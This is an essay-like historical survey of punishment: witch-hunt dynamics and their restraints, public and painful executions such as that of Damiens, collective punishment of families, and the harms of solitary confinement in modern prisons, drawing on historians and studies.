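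Printing and imitation probably played a part too. Among about 550 cities in Central Europe, a city was more likely to hold its first witch trial in the decade after printers issued new editions of Kramer's manual, and more likely if there had been trials nearby. The evidence for printing is rather weak, because cities near the presses were no more likely to start trials than distant ones, so anything else that changed in the same years might explain the link. The link with nearby trials is easier to believe. At Christmas 1628, a few months after Junius died, Protestants in Wertheim petitioned their count for more witch trials because Bamberg and Würzburg were "beginning to uproot this weed". They may have been competing with a rival church, or simply copying what they took to be a sensible precaution.

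### What stopped the chains

The most effective restraint on witch hunts was a court's refusal to act on denunciations. In Spain, Portugal and Italy, inquisitions handled most witchcraft cases and did not accept a confessed witch's word as valid evidence against an alleged accomplice. The Portuguese Inquisition executed perhaps ten witches in all. When a hunt spread from France into the Spanish Basque country, the inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías went from village to village taking statements, and reported that he had found no proof of a single act of witchcraft. By 1614 he had ended the hunt. These inquisitions were ruthless towards heretics, so their restraint with witches owed more to their standards of evidence than to mercy.

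Voltmer writes that northern Europe, including Britain, never adopted the criminal procedure that allowed torture, so courts there could not use forced denunciations to start further trials, and true witch hunts were extremely rare. Courts there still tried people for witchcraft, and Denmark executed about a thousand.

Appeals to higher courts could restrain a hunt too. Judges in a distant capital did not share the town's panic and had no reputation at stake. In France, the parlements supervised local judges, and in the Holy Roman Empire people could petition two imperial courts. Their complaints described the hunters' cruelty in detail, and Voltmer says reading them turned some jurists against the trials. But the small territories with the worst hunts were often the most closed to outside interference.

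Spee's book attacked the reasoning that kept *p* high. Defenders of the trials argued that denunciations must be true because the people denounced later confessed. Spee replied that they confessed because judges tortured them too, so their confessions proved no more than the denunciations did. Binsfeld argued that judges could not find the witches' leaders without denunciations. Spee compared this to a priest who has no wine for mass and decides to use vinegar because there is nothing else. He suggested that judges try the rack themselves for a few minutes before using it on anyone.

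It is unclear how many chains of accusations his book stopped. The Bamberg hunt had already begun to subside after Friedrich Förner, the assistant bishop who had promoted it, died in 1630. The elector of Trier unofficially prohibited witch trials in 1652, Louis XIV abolished them in France in 1682, and Maria Theresa effectively abolished them in the Habsburg lands after 1750. By then many courts were giving up judicial torture anyway. The last legal execution for witchcraft in Europe was in the Swiss canton of Glarus in 1782.

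### Fear or a wish to punish?

Much of the killing seems to have served practical purposes. Villagers who had lost a harvest to hail petitioned their lords to remove the people they thought responsible, and Voltmer finds that authorities rarely started a hunt against their subjects' wishes. Officials also had incentives to take part. Spee mentions inquisitors who received several thalers for each person they burned, and other officials won promotion. If sabbaths had been real, torturing a witch for the names of her fellow conspirators would have been preventive, like torturing a condemned robber to find his gang.

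Fear of harm does not fully explain the killings, though. The court at Bamberg pressed Junius for crimes, but he confessed only to killing a horse and desecrating a communion wafer. It executed him even though he had not confessed to harming any person, because renouncing God was enough. It is also hard to see prevention as the reason for burning alive those who refused to confess, since beheading would have made them equally harmless. The burnings may have been meant to frighten other suspects into confessing, but judges described these people as impenitent, which is a judgement about what they deserved. Voltmer writes that the leading witch-hunters claimed to be fighting a sect that deserved extermination.

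Their indifference to error is harder to interpret. Burning an innocent woman does nothing to protect the harvest, so a judge who cared only about safety had reason to welcome Spee's objections. Yet Spee reports that people who urged caution were called patrons of witches. This could mean that the hunters wanted somebody to suffer. But a judge who believed Binsfeld's figure of one false accusation in a hundred would have thought he was making very few mistakes, and the confessions he obtained through torture seemed to prove it.

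## Why were executions painful and public, and what did the crowds want?

European courts executed people in public mainly to frighten everyone else and to show who held power. They made some deaths far more painful than others so that onlookers could see how seriously the court took the crime. Many people came for other reasons, such as to pray with the condemned or to have a day out, and some sided with the condemned against the authorities.

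### What the sentences did

Hanging was the usual death for thieves, and it was slow. Until the 1870s British hangmen used a short drop, which tended to strangle the prisoner over several minutes instead of breaking his neck. Beheading was quicker and more honourable, and German courts often granted it as a favour.

Courts ordered more painful executions for worse crimes. To break a murderer on the wheel, a French executioner tied him to a wooden cross, smashed his limbs with an iron bar and laid him face up on a carriage wheel to die. German executioners struck the prisoner with a heavy wheel instead. He died quickly if they began at the neck and slowly if they began at the legs. Courts burned heretics and witches, among others. English traitors were dragged to the gallows on a hurdle. The executioner hanged them, cut them down while they were still alive, disembowelled them and cut them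 into quarters.

Courts were fairly open that one purpose was to frighten wrongdoers. According to the Archives municipales de Toulouse, most death sentences in the city ordered the display of the corpse "pour donner de la terreur aux méchants", to strike terror into the wicked. Officials carried these bodies to the town gibbet and left them to rot.

Making executions more painful for worse crimes fits the idea of proportionality, but a court that cared only about deterrence would also have reason to do it. If robbers and murderers face the same death, a robber risks no worse punishment by killing witnesses. Montesquieu made this argument in 1748 and gave China as his example, claiming that robbers there seldom murdered because only those who did so were cut to pieces.

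The penalty he had in mind was *lingchi*, which Europeans called death by a thousand cuts. The executioner sliced flesh from the prisoner, who was tied to a post, and then dismembered him. China abolished it in 1905 after nearly a thousand years, according to *Timothy Brooks*, a Canadian Historical Association prize citation for the history of the practice by Timothy Brook, Jérôme Bourgon and Gregory Blue. They argue that pain was not its main point. They found that the executioner typically sedated the prisoner with opium and killed him early on, according to a New Yorker notice quoted by the bookseller Akademika. The worst part was the shame of being cut to pieces, which mattered greatly to people who thought they owed their bodies to their parents. Most of the crimes that carried the penalty were grave, such as killing a paternal grandparent, but at least one man suffered it for cheating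 on his taxes.

European visitors treated lingchi as proof of a peculiarly Oriental cruelty. NYU's *Death by a Thousand Cuts* summarises the conclusion of three historians, who reject this view and place lingchi in a worldwide pattern of cruel punishment by states. France carried out an execution at least as cruel in 1757.

### The execution of Damiens

On 5 January 1757 a servant named Robert-François Damiens stabbed Louis XV in the side with a penknife at Versailles. According to *El caso Damiens y la desacralización de la monarquía francesa* (Cases Martínez, 2021), the king's physician thought the wound would not have kept another man from going to a ball. Damiens had used the smaller of the knife's two blades. He insisted that he only wanted to "touch" the king and make him listen to the people's complaints.

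The Parlement of Paris convicted Damiens of parricide, since the king was the father of his people. The sentence, translated in Liberty, Equality, Fraternity's *The Sentence against Damiens (1757)*, required him to kneel in front of the cathedral with a lit torch and ask forgiveness of God, the king and justice. On a scaffold in the Place de Grève, the executioner was to tear his flesh with pincers, burn the hand that had held the knife and pour molten lead and boiling oil into the wounds. Four horses would then pull him apart. The sentence also ordered officials to question him about accomplices under torture before the execution, a procedure called the *question préalable*. Clerks asked him for names again on the scaffold, according to World History Commons' *Decree of the Parlement of Paris against Robert–François Damiens*.

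Little of Damiens's execution went to plan, according to an account by Bouton, an officer of the watch, reproduced in Executed Today's *1757* (2008). The sulphur burned so feebly that it only scorched the skin of the hand. The horses pulled for a quarter of an hour without success, and failed again after the executioners changed their direction and added two more. Sanson, the chief executioner, saw no hope of finishing and asked for permission to cut Damiens up, but the clerk of the court ordered him to keep trying. After a horse fell and several more attempts failed, Sanson and another man cut through the thighs and shoulders with knives so that the horses could finish. Bouton saw Damiens's jaw still moving when all four limbs were off.

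The judges had copied the sentence of François Ravaillac, who murdered Henry IV in 1610, and no executioner in Paris had carried out a quartering since. Soula (2019), in *L'écartèlement de Damiens ou la raison des supplices*, argues that the punishment followed logically from the law and society of the time and was not a relic. Michel Foucault, who opened *Discipline and Punish* (1975) with Bouton's account, thought such ceremonies repaired the king's injured power by displaying how far it exceeded the criminal's. This would explain why the officials went on punishing Damiens after he was dead and could no longer feel pain, by burning his body, scattering the ashes and demolishing the house where he was born.

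The order to keep trying is harder to explain. The spectators had already seen enough to frighten them, so by the test of excess the order suggests that somebody wanted the extra pain. But a clerk with no authority to change a royal court's sentence might have given it out of caution, and Bouton doesn't record whether the clerk had asked the judges.

### Secret strangling and frequent pardons

Few people died as Damiens did. French courts often attached a secret clause to a sentence, called a *retentum*, which told the executioner to strangle the prisoner before lighting the fire, or after a certain number of blows or hours on the wheel. Jean Calas, the Toulouse merchant whom Voltaire later campaigned to exonerate, lay broken for two hours before the executioner strangled him. In England, women who killed their husbands or counterfeited coins could be burned, but the executioner normally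 strangled them first. When Catherine Hayes was burned in 1726, the flames drove the executioner back before he could strangle her.

The secrecy is good evidence that the judges' motive was to frighten the crowd. If they had thought a murderer deserved hours of agony, they would have had no reason to spare him most of it while letting the crowd believe he had felt it. The deception resembles the tropical-island sentence, with its faked footage of the convict in prison. The opium at a lingchi execution is similar evidence, though nobody there concealed the cutting.

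Secret mercy had limits. The executioner still broke Calas's bones while he was conscious, and courts often refused to have heretics and witches strangled before burning if they would not repent. As with the witches who would not confess, the threat may have had a practical purpose, but carrying it out looks more like retribution when the prisoner was already at the stake and plainly would not change his mind.

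English courts showed restraint mostly by not carrying out death sentences. By the early nineteenth century, more than 200 offences carried the death penalty under what critics called the "Bloody Code". In *The Hanging Tree* (1994), the historian V. A. C. Gatrell estimates that courts in England and Wales condemned about 35,000 people between 1770 and 1830 and hanged about 7,000. Devereaux's *Introduction* (2023) to his history of English executions shows how much a condemned person's chances depended on where the trial took place. During the 1750s, judges on one Welsh circuit condemned 41 people for property crimes and let one hang, while in London 449 were condemned and 306 hanged.

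Judges spared so many of the thieves they condemned that they can hardly have believed both that every one deserved to die and that deserved punishments must be carried out. Douglas Hay argued in 1975 that the gap between death sentences and executions was useful to the men who ran the system. A poor man's life might depend on a landowner's good word, so the threat of hanging and the hope of a pardon both taught deference. Devereaux finds that most provincial pardons left no record of the reasons, which makes Hay's argument hard to test. But Devereaux does cite a judge in 1750 who doubted a verdict and still wanted half a dozen local gentlemen to petition before he acted.

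Parliament wanted murderers to suffer more than thieves, so its Murder Act of 1752 sent murderers' corpses to surgeons for dissection or had them hung in chains. Many people feared that a dissected body might still feel the knife. Devereaux nonetheless considers the Act fairly humane by the standards of the time, because it limited the extra punishment to murderers and inflicted it after death.

### What the crowds came for

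Executions were often religious occasions. Richard van Dülmen's *Theatre of Horror* (published in German in 1985) describes German crowds that sang hymns and prayed with the condemned person, whom they called the "poor sinner". Someone who died penitent could hope for heaven, and a good death reassured the people watching about their own. Richard Evans's *Rituals of Retribution* (1996) also stresses the solemnity of early modern German executions, and describes epileptics who drank the blood of the beheaded as a cure. This suggests they did not see the dead man only as an object of hatred.

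London seems to have been rowdier. Thomas Laqueur argued in 1989 that English officials staged hangings so carelessly that the crowd became the main actor, and that the mood was closer to carnival than to a lesson in state power. The descriptions come mostly from educated observers who despised the crowds, and *Ordering the Mob* (White, 2009) uses little-known sources to question this picture. Crowd sizes are less disputed. Gatrell's book puts a normal crowd at 3,000 to 7,000, according to its description on ThriftBooks. Some 100,000 people were said to have gathered for the execution of one famous pair of murderers, and about thirty died in the crush.

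Crowds hated bungled executions. German executioners who missed with the sword risked being stoned, and Charles V's code, the Carolina, required judges to proclaim beforehand that nobody was allowed to attack the executioner if his work went wrong. This anger could come from pity or from a feeling that the executioner had spoiled a sacred ceremony. Either way, it suggests that crowds did not simply want as much pain as possible.

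The people at Damiens's execution disagreed about him. The *Gazette d'Amsterdam* reported that the priest's care for him edified the spectators. One of the executioner's men was drunk and had forgotten to buy the sulphur, wax and lead, and the crowd grew angry at the delay. Cases Martínez writes that most of the nearby shopkeepers refused to sell the materials because they sympathised with the prisoner. A servant named Paumier was sent to the Bastille for saying that Damiens must be a great saint in paradise. Informers reported about 25 people for similar talk in 1757 and 1758.

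Casanova, who had rented a window, recalled in his memoirs that he turned away and stopped his ears several times, while two women in his party did not move. They told him that their horror at the man's wickedness kept them from feeling compassion, and he only pretended to believe them. The newspaper *Courrier d'Avignon* made a similar claim, that only the killer of a beloved king could suffer so much without spectators' pity for his pain overcoming their horror at his crime. Six years earlier, the London magistrate Henry Fielding had described the same problem for officials, who had to make the public hate the crime more than it disliked the pain.

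Some crowds punished people more harshly than the court had. In 1756 Londoners pelted James Egan to death in the pillory, though the law intended the pillory only to shame him. He belonged to a gang that had framed innocent people to collect the rewards. His killing is better evidence of a popular wish for retribution than attendance at a hanging, because the people throwing stones had chosen the victim and the severity themselves.

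### People who killed in order to be executed

In German-speaking lands and Scandinavia, some people committed murder because they wanted the state to execute them, a practice the historian Kathy Stuart calls "suicide by proxy". Catholics and Lutherans generally believed that suicides went to hell but that God could forgive a murderer. A capital crime gave the killer time to repent before the execution (Watt, *Suicide by Proxy in Early Modern Germany*, a review of Stuart's 2023 book). The victims were almost always young children, because killers believed that children were free of sin and certain to be saved (Central European History Society, *2007-2008 Hans Rosenberg Article Prize Laudatio*, 2025). Stuart found that the practice was much more widespread than historians had thought.

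The scaffold was an incentive for these killers, and the pious ceremony that comforted a penitent prisoner must have made it a stronger one. In 1767 Denmark stopped executing people who murdered in order to die, and sentenced them to lifelong hard labour and flogging instead. This made sense if punishment exists to prevent crime. But a retributivist who follows Kant would have to execute a child's murderer even though he wanted to die and his execution might encourage others.

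### Why public cruelty declined

England first abandoned the painful methods of execution, then most hangings, and finally public executions. Devereaux finds that officials were shortening traitors' suffering by the 1690s. Parliament ended the burning of women in 1790. Death sentences fell from well over 400 in 1837 to 56 in 1839, according to a review of *The Hanging Tree*, but hangings stayed public for another three decades. None of the best-known explanations accounts for all of these changes.

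Foucault thought that rulers changed their methods because public torture worked badly and gave crowds a chance to side with the condemned. In his view, prisons and timetables offered a steadier kind of power, which trained people instead of marking their bodies. Cases Martínez finds some support for this in the aftermath of the Damiens affair. When the government hanged a minor court official, Mauriceau de la Motte, for seditious words in 1758, people in the crowd objected that nobody should die for talking. Foucault's account also fits Joseph II of Austria, who abolished the death penalty for nearly all crimes in 1787 and made convicts haul barges up the Danube, which killed many of them out of public view. But the timing is a problem for the account, because the worst penalties had become rare long before there were modern prisons to replace them.

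Pieter Spierenburg makes this objection in *The Spectacle of Suffering* (1984), a study based mainly on Amsterdam. He drew on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who argued that as states took control of violence and people came to depend on more strangers, they learned to restrain themselves and became more easily disgusted. On this view, early rulers displayed corpses because their hold on power was insecure, and elites gradually came to find the practice repugnant. This explanation fits a slow decline better than Foucault's, but it does not explain why London hanged 96 people in 1785, including twenty at once.

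Lynn Hunt, in *Inventing Human Rights* (2007), gives more weight to sympathy. She suggests that novels written as letters, such as Samuel Richardson's *Clarissa*, taught eighteenth-century readers to feel what strangers felt. Steven Pinker includes this idea in his account of a wider humanitarian revolution in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). England doesn't fit this account well, since it had Richardson and a huge reading public but still hanged more common criminals than any other nation. Sympathy may have done more to make people dislike the sight of pain than to make them oppose killing. Gatrell, as quoted in Socialist Review, concluded that in hiding executions the Victorians "consulted their own feelings and not those of the punished".

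Devereaux prefers a more local and practical explanation. Respectable Londoners objected to gruesome displays and disorderly crowds near their homes, newspapers repeated their complaints, and Parliament met in the same city. In 1783 officials ended the long procession to the gallows at Tyburn and began hanging people outside Newgate Prison instead. I find this the most convincing explanation for England, though it depends on the change in feeling that Spierenburg and Hunt describe, because people had to find the displays offensive before they complained.

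The move to private hangings in 1868 supports Gatrell's suspicion about whose feelings mattered. Britain's last public hanging, on 26 May 1868, was that of Michael Barrett, an Irish republican whose bomb had killed twelve people. The journalist George Augustus Sala watched him convulse in front of a crowd that included workers who had stopped on their way to work. Three months later Sala watched a nineteen-year-old railway porter die inside Maidstone Gaol, where the short drop worked no better. He thought this hanging commendably orderly, but probably more harrowing than a public one for the two dozen people close enough to hear the boy gurgle.

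### Where public executions continued

The United States held its last fully public execution on 14 August 1936, when about 20,000 people watched the hanging of Rainey Bethea in Owensboro, Kentucky. Bethea, a young Black man, had raped and killed an elderly white woman. Both crimes could be punished by death, but Kentucky electrocuted murderers inside the state penitentiary and allowed rapists to be hanged in the county where they had committed the crime. The prosecutor charged Bethea only with rape so that he could be hanged there in public.

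France guillotined the murderer Eugen Weidmann outside a prison in Versailles on 17 June 1939. The execution ran late, into daylight, and people photographed and filmed it. Embarrassed, the government banned public executions within days, but it went on guillotining people in prisons until 1977.

Public executions are now rare even in countries that still execute people. Amnesty International's *Death sentences and executions 2025* recorded 2,707 executions that year, not counting the thousands Amnesty believes took place in China. At least 17 of the recorded executions were public, 11 in Iran and 6 in Afghanistan, according to Amnesty International's *Death penalty in 2025* (2026). The Taliban have held public executions in sports stadiums, where relatives of the murder victim have shot the condemned person. Under the Taliban's interpretation of Islamic law, those relatives may instead forgive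 the killer and stop the execution.

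## Why have the innocent been punished along with the guilty?

Rulers have punished innocent people mainly to frighten those who loved them or lived near them, and sometimes because they expected the sons of a man they had killed to take revenge. Some rulers and theologians also believed that families share guilt, or that children inherit it. People whom suspected witches named as accomplices under torture were at least accused of a crime, but a traitor's daughter could lose her home, her freedom or her life without being accused of anything.

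### Families and neighbours

Imperial Chinese law regularly punished a traitor's relatives along with him. The Tang code of 653 prescribed beheading for a man who plotted rebellion and strangulation for his father and any sons aged sixteen or over. His wife, daughters, sons under sixteen, brothers and sisters were to be enslaved, and his uncles and nephews exiled. The harshest penalty, the "extermination of nine kindreds", in principle extended to relatives several generations above and below the offender.

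The most famous case is the Confucian scholar Fang Xiaoru. In 1402 the Prince of Yan seized the throne from his nephew and ordered Fang, who had served the nephew, to draft the proclamation announcing the prince's accession. In the traditional story, Fang refused. The prince threatened to exterminate nine degrees of his kin, and Fang told him to make it ten. The prince then counted Fang's students and friends as the tenth degree and had 873 people killed. Accounts differ even on how Fang died, so the number may be unreliable.

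Chinese governments also made neighbours answer for each other. According to the historian Sima Qian, the minister Shang Yang divided the households of the state of Qin into groups of five and ten in the fourth century BCE. Anyone who concealed a neighbour's crime faced being cut in two at the waist, and anyone who reported one earned the same reward as a soldier who took an enemy's head. Medieval England had a much milder system called frankpledge, in which a group of about ten men paid a fine if they failed to produce a member accused of a crime.

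English law punished the families of traitors and felons by cutting off their inheritance. A death sentence for treason or felony brought attainder, which stripped the convict of his lands and goods and "corrupted" his blood, so his children could inherit nothing from him, or through him from their grandparents. Parliament abolished what remained of attainder in 1870.

Nazi Germany revived family punishment under the name *Sippenhaft*, or kin liability. After Claus von Stauffenberg's bomb failed to kill Hitler in July 1944, Heinrich Himmler told party leaders that the whole Stauffenberg family would be wiped out. But the regime imprisoned most of the relatives and killed few of them. It sent Stauffenberg's pregnant wife to a concentration camp and put their children in a home under a false surname.

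*Situation of human rights in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2025), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), finds that North Korea still runs at least four political prison camps and imprisons relatives of the accused in them. It adds that officials have reportedly applied guilt by association less rigorously in recent years, and that camps have released some children and grandchildren. This is thin evidence of reform, because the government denies that the camps exist and OHCHR says information about them is very limited. Human Rights Watch's *North Korea* (2026) called on the government to end collective punishment. Kim (2026), reporting in Korean for Voice of America, writes that a later report by the UN Secretary-General, covering the year to May 2026, urged North Korea to dismantle every camp and stop arresting people for their political views or family background.

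### Does it deter?

The idea behind deterrence is that some people will risk their own lives but not their children's. The English jurist William Blackstone defended the forfeiture of traitors' estates on this ground in the 1760s. He thought it used a man's love for his family to keep him from treason and gave every relative and dependant a reason to hold him back.

Daryl Levinson, an American law professor, developed the second half of this argument in *Collective Sanctions* (2003). Relatives, neighbours and colleagues often know what someone is planning long before the police do, and can stop him with less effort. A government that threatens the group makes its members police one another. On this account, a government has reason to punish a group that is well placed to watch and control its members, whether or not it thinks the group is guilty. Shang Yang's rules fit this well, since they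 punished silence and rewarded denunciation.

An invented example shows when such threats add most. Suppose the police catch one smuggler in ten, and each serves ten years. A smuggler then faces an expected sentence of one year. If the court also jails his three brothers for ten years each, and he minds a year of a brother's imprisonment half as much as a year of his own, his expected loss rises to 2.5 years:

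0.1 × (10 + 3 × 10 × 0.5) = 2.5

A court could produce the same fear by jailing only the offender, for 25 years, as by jailing him and his brothers for a total of 40. Punishing the brothers is more wasteful as long as the court can still increase the offender's own sentence. It cannot do so with a traitor who already faces death, which may be why governments have so often reserved family punishment for treason.

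Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, reach a related result for crimes whose culprit is hidden in a crowd. Once the sentence reaches its maximum, the authorities have an incentive to punish a group that includes innocent people. They do not recommend this, and argue that officials who do it usually discount or ignore the harm to the innocent, sometimes out of bigotry. If officials give no weight to the brothers' thirty years, jailing them seems worthwhile.

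The best evidence on deterrence comes from Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses during the second Palestinian uprising. In *Counter-Suicide-Terrorism*, Benmelech, Berrebi and Klor (2015) used records of demolitions and suicide attacks to compare places and periods that had more demolitions with those that had fewer. Suicide attacks fell immediately and significantly when the army demolished the homes of suicide bombers and other militants, though the effect faded with time and distance. When the army demolished houses because of their location, regardless of who owned them, attacks rose. The study also found that Palestinian deaths had no consistent effect on attacks.

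Benmelech and colleagues conclude that selective violence works and indiscriminate violence backfires. The demolitions they count as selective hit families connected to an attacker, which is what Blackstone's argument and Levinson's both require. But the army was not punishing only the guilty. A suicide bomber is already dead when the house is demolished, and the people who lose it are his parents, wife or children.

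The study cannot easily show which of the two arguments is right, since bombers may have held back to protect their families, or families may have stopped their sons. Some Israeli officers believed that families had stopped them. A military committee advised against punitive demolitions in 2005, but its head, General Udi Shani, told The New Republic that most of the military and security professionals wanted to keep them because they had seen families turn in would-be attackers. He said the committee's reasons included moral concerns and public relations. Israel stopped most of the demolitions that year and resumed them in 2014.

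Deterrence explains less about punishments carried out after a threat has failed. Fang had already refused, so killing his students could not change his answer. The killings could still have warned other officials, and a usurper had good reason to show that he kept his word, but he may also have simply acted out of rage. Hiding the Stauffenberg children under a new surname is harder to explain as a warning, because nobody was supposed to know where they were.

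### Did rulers fear revenge?

Aristotle quotes a Greek proverb that only a fool kills the father and lets the sons live. The advice made sense where sons had a duty to avenge their fathers, and for a usurper whose rivals might rally around an heir.

If fear of revenge were the main reason, rulers would have concentrated on people who could one day fight. The Tang code partly fits, because it prescribed death for adult sons and only slavery for women. But it also let younger boys live, who had the most years left to take revenge. Slavery may have seemed enough to make them harmless. English attainder makes more sense as a precaution, since a traitor's son without land could not raise an army. Parliament often restored the estates of sons who proved loyal, which it would have had no reason to do if it thought treason was inherited.

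Rulers could also choose to spare the families of the guilty. In the Second Book of Kings, Amaziah, king of Judah, executed the officials who had murdered his father but spared their children, because the law of Moses forbade killing children for their fathers' crimes.

### Inherited guilt

The law that Amaziah obeyed is Deuteronomy 24:16, which forbids courts to put parents to death for their children's crimes, or children for their parents'. Yet in the Ten Commandments, at Exodus 20:5, God promises to punish children for the sins of their fathers to the third and fourth generation of those who hate him. The two passages cannot be reconciled simply by saying that Deuteronomy limits human judges and Exodus describes God, because in Ezekiel 18 God rejects a proverb about children suffering for what their fathers ate, and declares that a son shall not bear his father's guilt.

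The rabbis of the Talmud gave more than one answer to the problem of children being punished for their parents' sins. In one passage, God punishes only children who continue in those sins and so are guilty themselves. In another, a rabbi says that Moses decreed that later generations would be punished for their ancestors' sins, and that Ezekiel cancelled the decree. Both answers were ways to keep the principle that people suffer only for what they did.

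Augustine of Hippo (354–430), the most influential theologian of the Latin Church, went the other way. He taught that all human beings inherit original sin, meaning guilt as well as weakness, from Adam. He had several arguments:

- The Latin text of Paul's letter to the Romans said that all people had sinned "in" Adam. Most modern translators think that the Greek means "because all sinned".
- The Church baptised babies for the forgiveness of sins. They had committed none of their own, so they must have inherited one.
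- Babies fall ill, suffer and die, and a just God would not allow this if they were innocent.

Augustine's doctrine of inherited guilt implied that infants who died unbaptised went to hell, though he thought their punishment would be the mildest of all. His opponent Julian of Eclanum, an Italian bishop, replied that there is no sin without an act of will, and accused Augustine of worshipping a God who persecuted newborns. Augustine's strongest answer was that anyone who believed in a just and all-powerful God had to explain why babies suffered, and inherited guilt explained it.

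Augustine's argument for original sin assumes that suffering must be deserved, so anyone who accepts it can find guilt wherever there is pain. But Augustine still believed that punishment must be deserved. He would not have needed the doctrine if he had been content for God to punish the innocent.

Later Catholic theologians softened his conclusion. In the twelfth century Peter Abelard reduced the infants' punishment to the loss of the vision of God, and Thomas Aquinas held that they did not even grieve over that loss. This painless state became known as limbo. The modern Catholic catechism says that Adam's descendants bear no personal fault for original sin, and in 2007 a Vatican theological commission found serious reasons to hope that unbaptised infants are saved.

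Secular rulers made cruder claims about blood. Himmler justified the threat to the Stauffenbergs by saying that traitors had bad blood, and Kim Il Sung, North Korea's first leader, reportedly said that the state must eliminate the "seed" of class enemies through three generations. North Korea also gives its citizens a hereditary class status called *songbun*, and OHCHR finds that discrimination based on it remains pervasive. People's descent counts against them even when no relative has just been arrested, so the belief in bad blood seems to be more than an excuse for threatening families.

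Even ancient collective punishments did not always rest on a belief in shared guilt. Lanni (2017), in *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens*, argues that the Athenians saw them mostly as a deterrent, in contrast to the older view that Greek collective punishments reflected a primitive idea of collective guilt. She also argues that their long history in Greek culture made them less repugnant to Athenians than they are to modern people.

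### Can people accept it without blaming the victim?

In modern baseball, when a pitcher hits a batter with the ball, the other team's pitcher may retaliate by hitting one of the first pitcher's teammates. Pitches travel at 80 to 100 miles per hour and can break bones. In *Revenge without responsibility* (2012), Cushman, Durwin and Lively asked American fans whether this retaliation was morally acceptable.

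In one study, researchers surveyed 145 people outside stadiums in Boston and New York. In one version of the story, a pitcher deliberately broke a star batter's elbow, and the victim's team then hit one of that pitcher's teammates. Of fans who read this version, 44 percent found the retaliation acceptable, compared with 19 percent when the team instead hit a player from an uninvolved third team. In a second study, 70 percent accepted hitting the offending pitcher and 39 percent accepted hitting his teammate. Loyalty also mattered. Among fans outside the Boston stadium, 67 percent approved when their own team retaliated, compared with 43 percent when their team was the target.

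In the fourth study, 131 members of online baseball forums judged whether the teammate was morally responsible for the original injury. Among the 80 who approved of hitting him, only 25 percent said he was.

The order of the questions also mattered. People who judged the retaliation before the teammate's responsibility tended to give matching answers, but when they judged responsibility first, there was no significant relationship between the two judgments. Cushman and colleagues take this to suggest that people who have approved a punishment may then invent blame to justify it. If so, some talk of tainted blood could have come after the decision to punish a family.

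Baseball differs greatly from the camps, because players choose a game with known risks and a bruise is far less serious than an execution. Fans who approved of retaliation may also have just been reporting the sport's unwritten rules, although those who thought retaliation was more common were not significantly more likely to approve of it.

Blame seems to matter more when people punish a whole group. Experiments have found that people assign more collective responsibility to a group that looks like a single unit, and are more willing to punish it, provided it cannot retaliate. Few groups are closer to a single unit than a family, and a prisoner's family can rarely retaliate.

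### Desert and the law

Neither form of retributivism supports punishing people who have done no wrong. The positive form gives no reason to punish them, and the negative form forbids it. But someone who wants to kill a traitor's son can set aside what the son deserves and appeal to deterrence, as Shang Yang could have done, or claim that the son shares his father's guilt. The principle protects the innocent only if the punisher limits guilt to what each person did, much as proportionality restrains him only if he judges the crime soberly.

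One can also avoid the question by denying that the measure is a punishment. Defenders of attainder could say that the children lost nothing of their own, because they had no right to the estate while their father lived. Jurists had similarly defended judicial torture by classing it as a means of gathering evidence.

Modern law mostly rejects collective punishment. The United States Constitution forbids corruption of blood for treason. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 protects civilians under the control of an enemy or occupying power, and its Article 33 forbids punishing any of them for an offence that "he or she has not personally committed". The Third Convention forbids collective punishment of prisoners of war for individual acts. These Geneva rules do not cover how North Korea treats its own citizens in peacetime, which falls under human rights law.

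Israel's Supreme Court has repeatedly allowed punitive home demolitions, reasoning that their purpose is to deter, not to punish. That defence is awkward under Article 33 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which also prohibits "all measures of intimidation".

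## How much suffering do modern prisons inflict, and is it intended?

Modern prisons inflict suffering on a very large scale, but the people who run them rarely say that suffering is the aim. Courts decide how long someone loses their liberty. Prison managers add isolation, mostly to keep order, and governments add heat and crowding by not paying for better conditions. Some politicians promise that prisoners will have a terrible time, but everyone else's motives are harder to judge.

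### Solitary confinement and the 15-day limit

The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016), known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, treat the loss of liberty as painful in itself. Under the rules, prisons should not add to that pain unless discipline or a justified separation requires it.

The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules define solitary confinement as confinement for 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, and call it prolonged after 15 consecutive days. They prohibit prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement, collective punishment, and cells that are dark or constantly lit. They allow shorter isolation only as a last resort, and never as part of a court's sentence. Juan Méndez, then the UN's special rapporteur on torture, proposed the 15-day limit in 2011 because he thought some of the psychological harm could become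 irreversible after that. The General Assembly described the Rules as non-binding, so governments can ignore them unless the isolation also breaks another law, such as the ban on torture.

Counts of people held in isolation in the United States differ by more than a factor of two. *Calculating Torture* (2023), by Solitary Watch and Unlock the Box, found that prisons and jails were isolating more than 122,000 people for at least 22 hours on a given day. If that day was typical, this amounts to about 45 million days of isolation a year. *Time-In-Cell* (2022), a survey of prison systems by the Correctional Leaders Association and Liman Center, counted only people isolated for 15 consecutive days or more. Its total was almost 50,000, according to the news site TheBlaze.

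Much of the gap comes from who is counted. A man on his twelfth day alone in a county jail appears in the first total but not in the second. The Journalist's Resource points out that the survey leaves out local jails and dates from July 2021, during a lull in Covid infections, while the larger estimate describes mid-2019. The survey also depends on what prison systems choose to report. Its earlier rounds gave 80,000 to 100,000 people in 2014 and more than 67,000 in 2016, so the use of long isolation has probably fallen.

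Legal limits on solitary confinement depend heavily on enforcement, as Canada's experience shows. A 2019 law replaced the country's segregation cells with "structured intervention units", where prisoners were supposed to get at least four hours a day outside their cells. Criminologists Jane Sprott and Anthony Doob studied government records and found in 2021 that about 28 percent of stays still met the definition of solitary confinement. About another 10 percent met it and also exceeded the 15-day limit.

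### What isolation does to people

Kaba, Lewis and colleagues (2014), in *Solitary Confinement and Risk of Self-Harm Among Jail Inmates*, examined medical records from 244,699 stays in New York City's jails between 2010 and 2013. Prisoners harmed themselves 2,182 times, and seven of these acts were fatal. The 7.3 percent of stays that included any solitary confinement accounted for 53.3 percent of the acts of self-harm. After adjusting for mental illness, age, ethnicity and length of stay, the researchers found that the odds of self-harm were 6.9 times as high for people who had been in solitary at some point.

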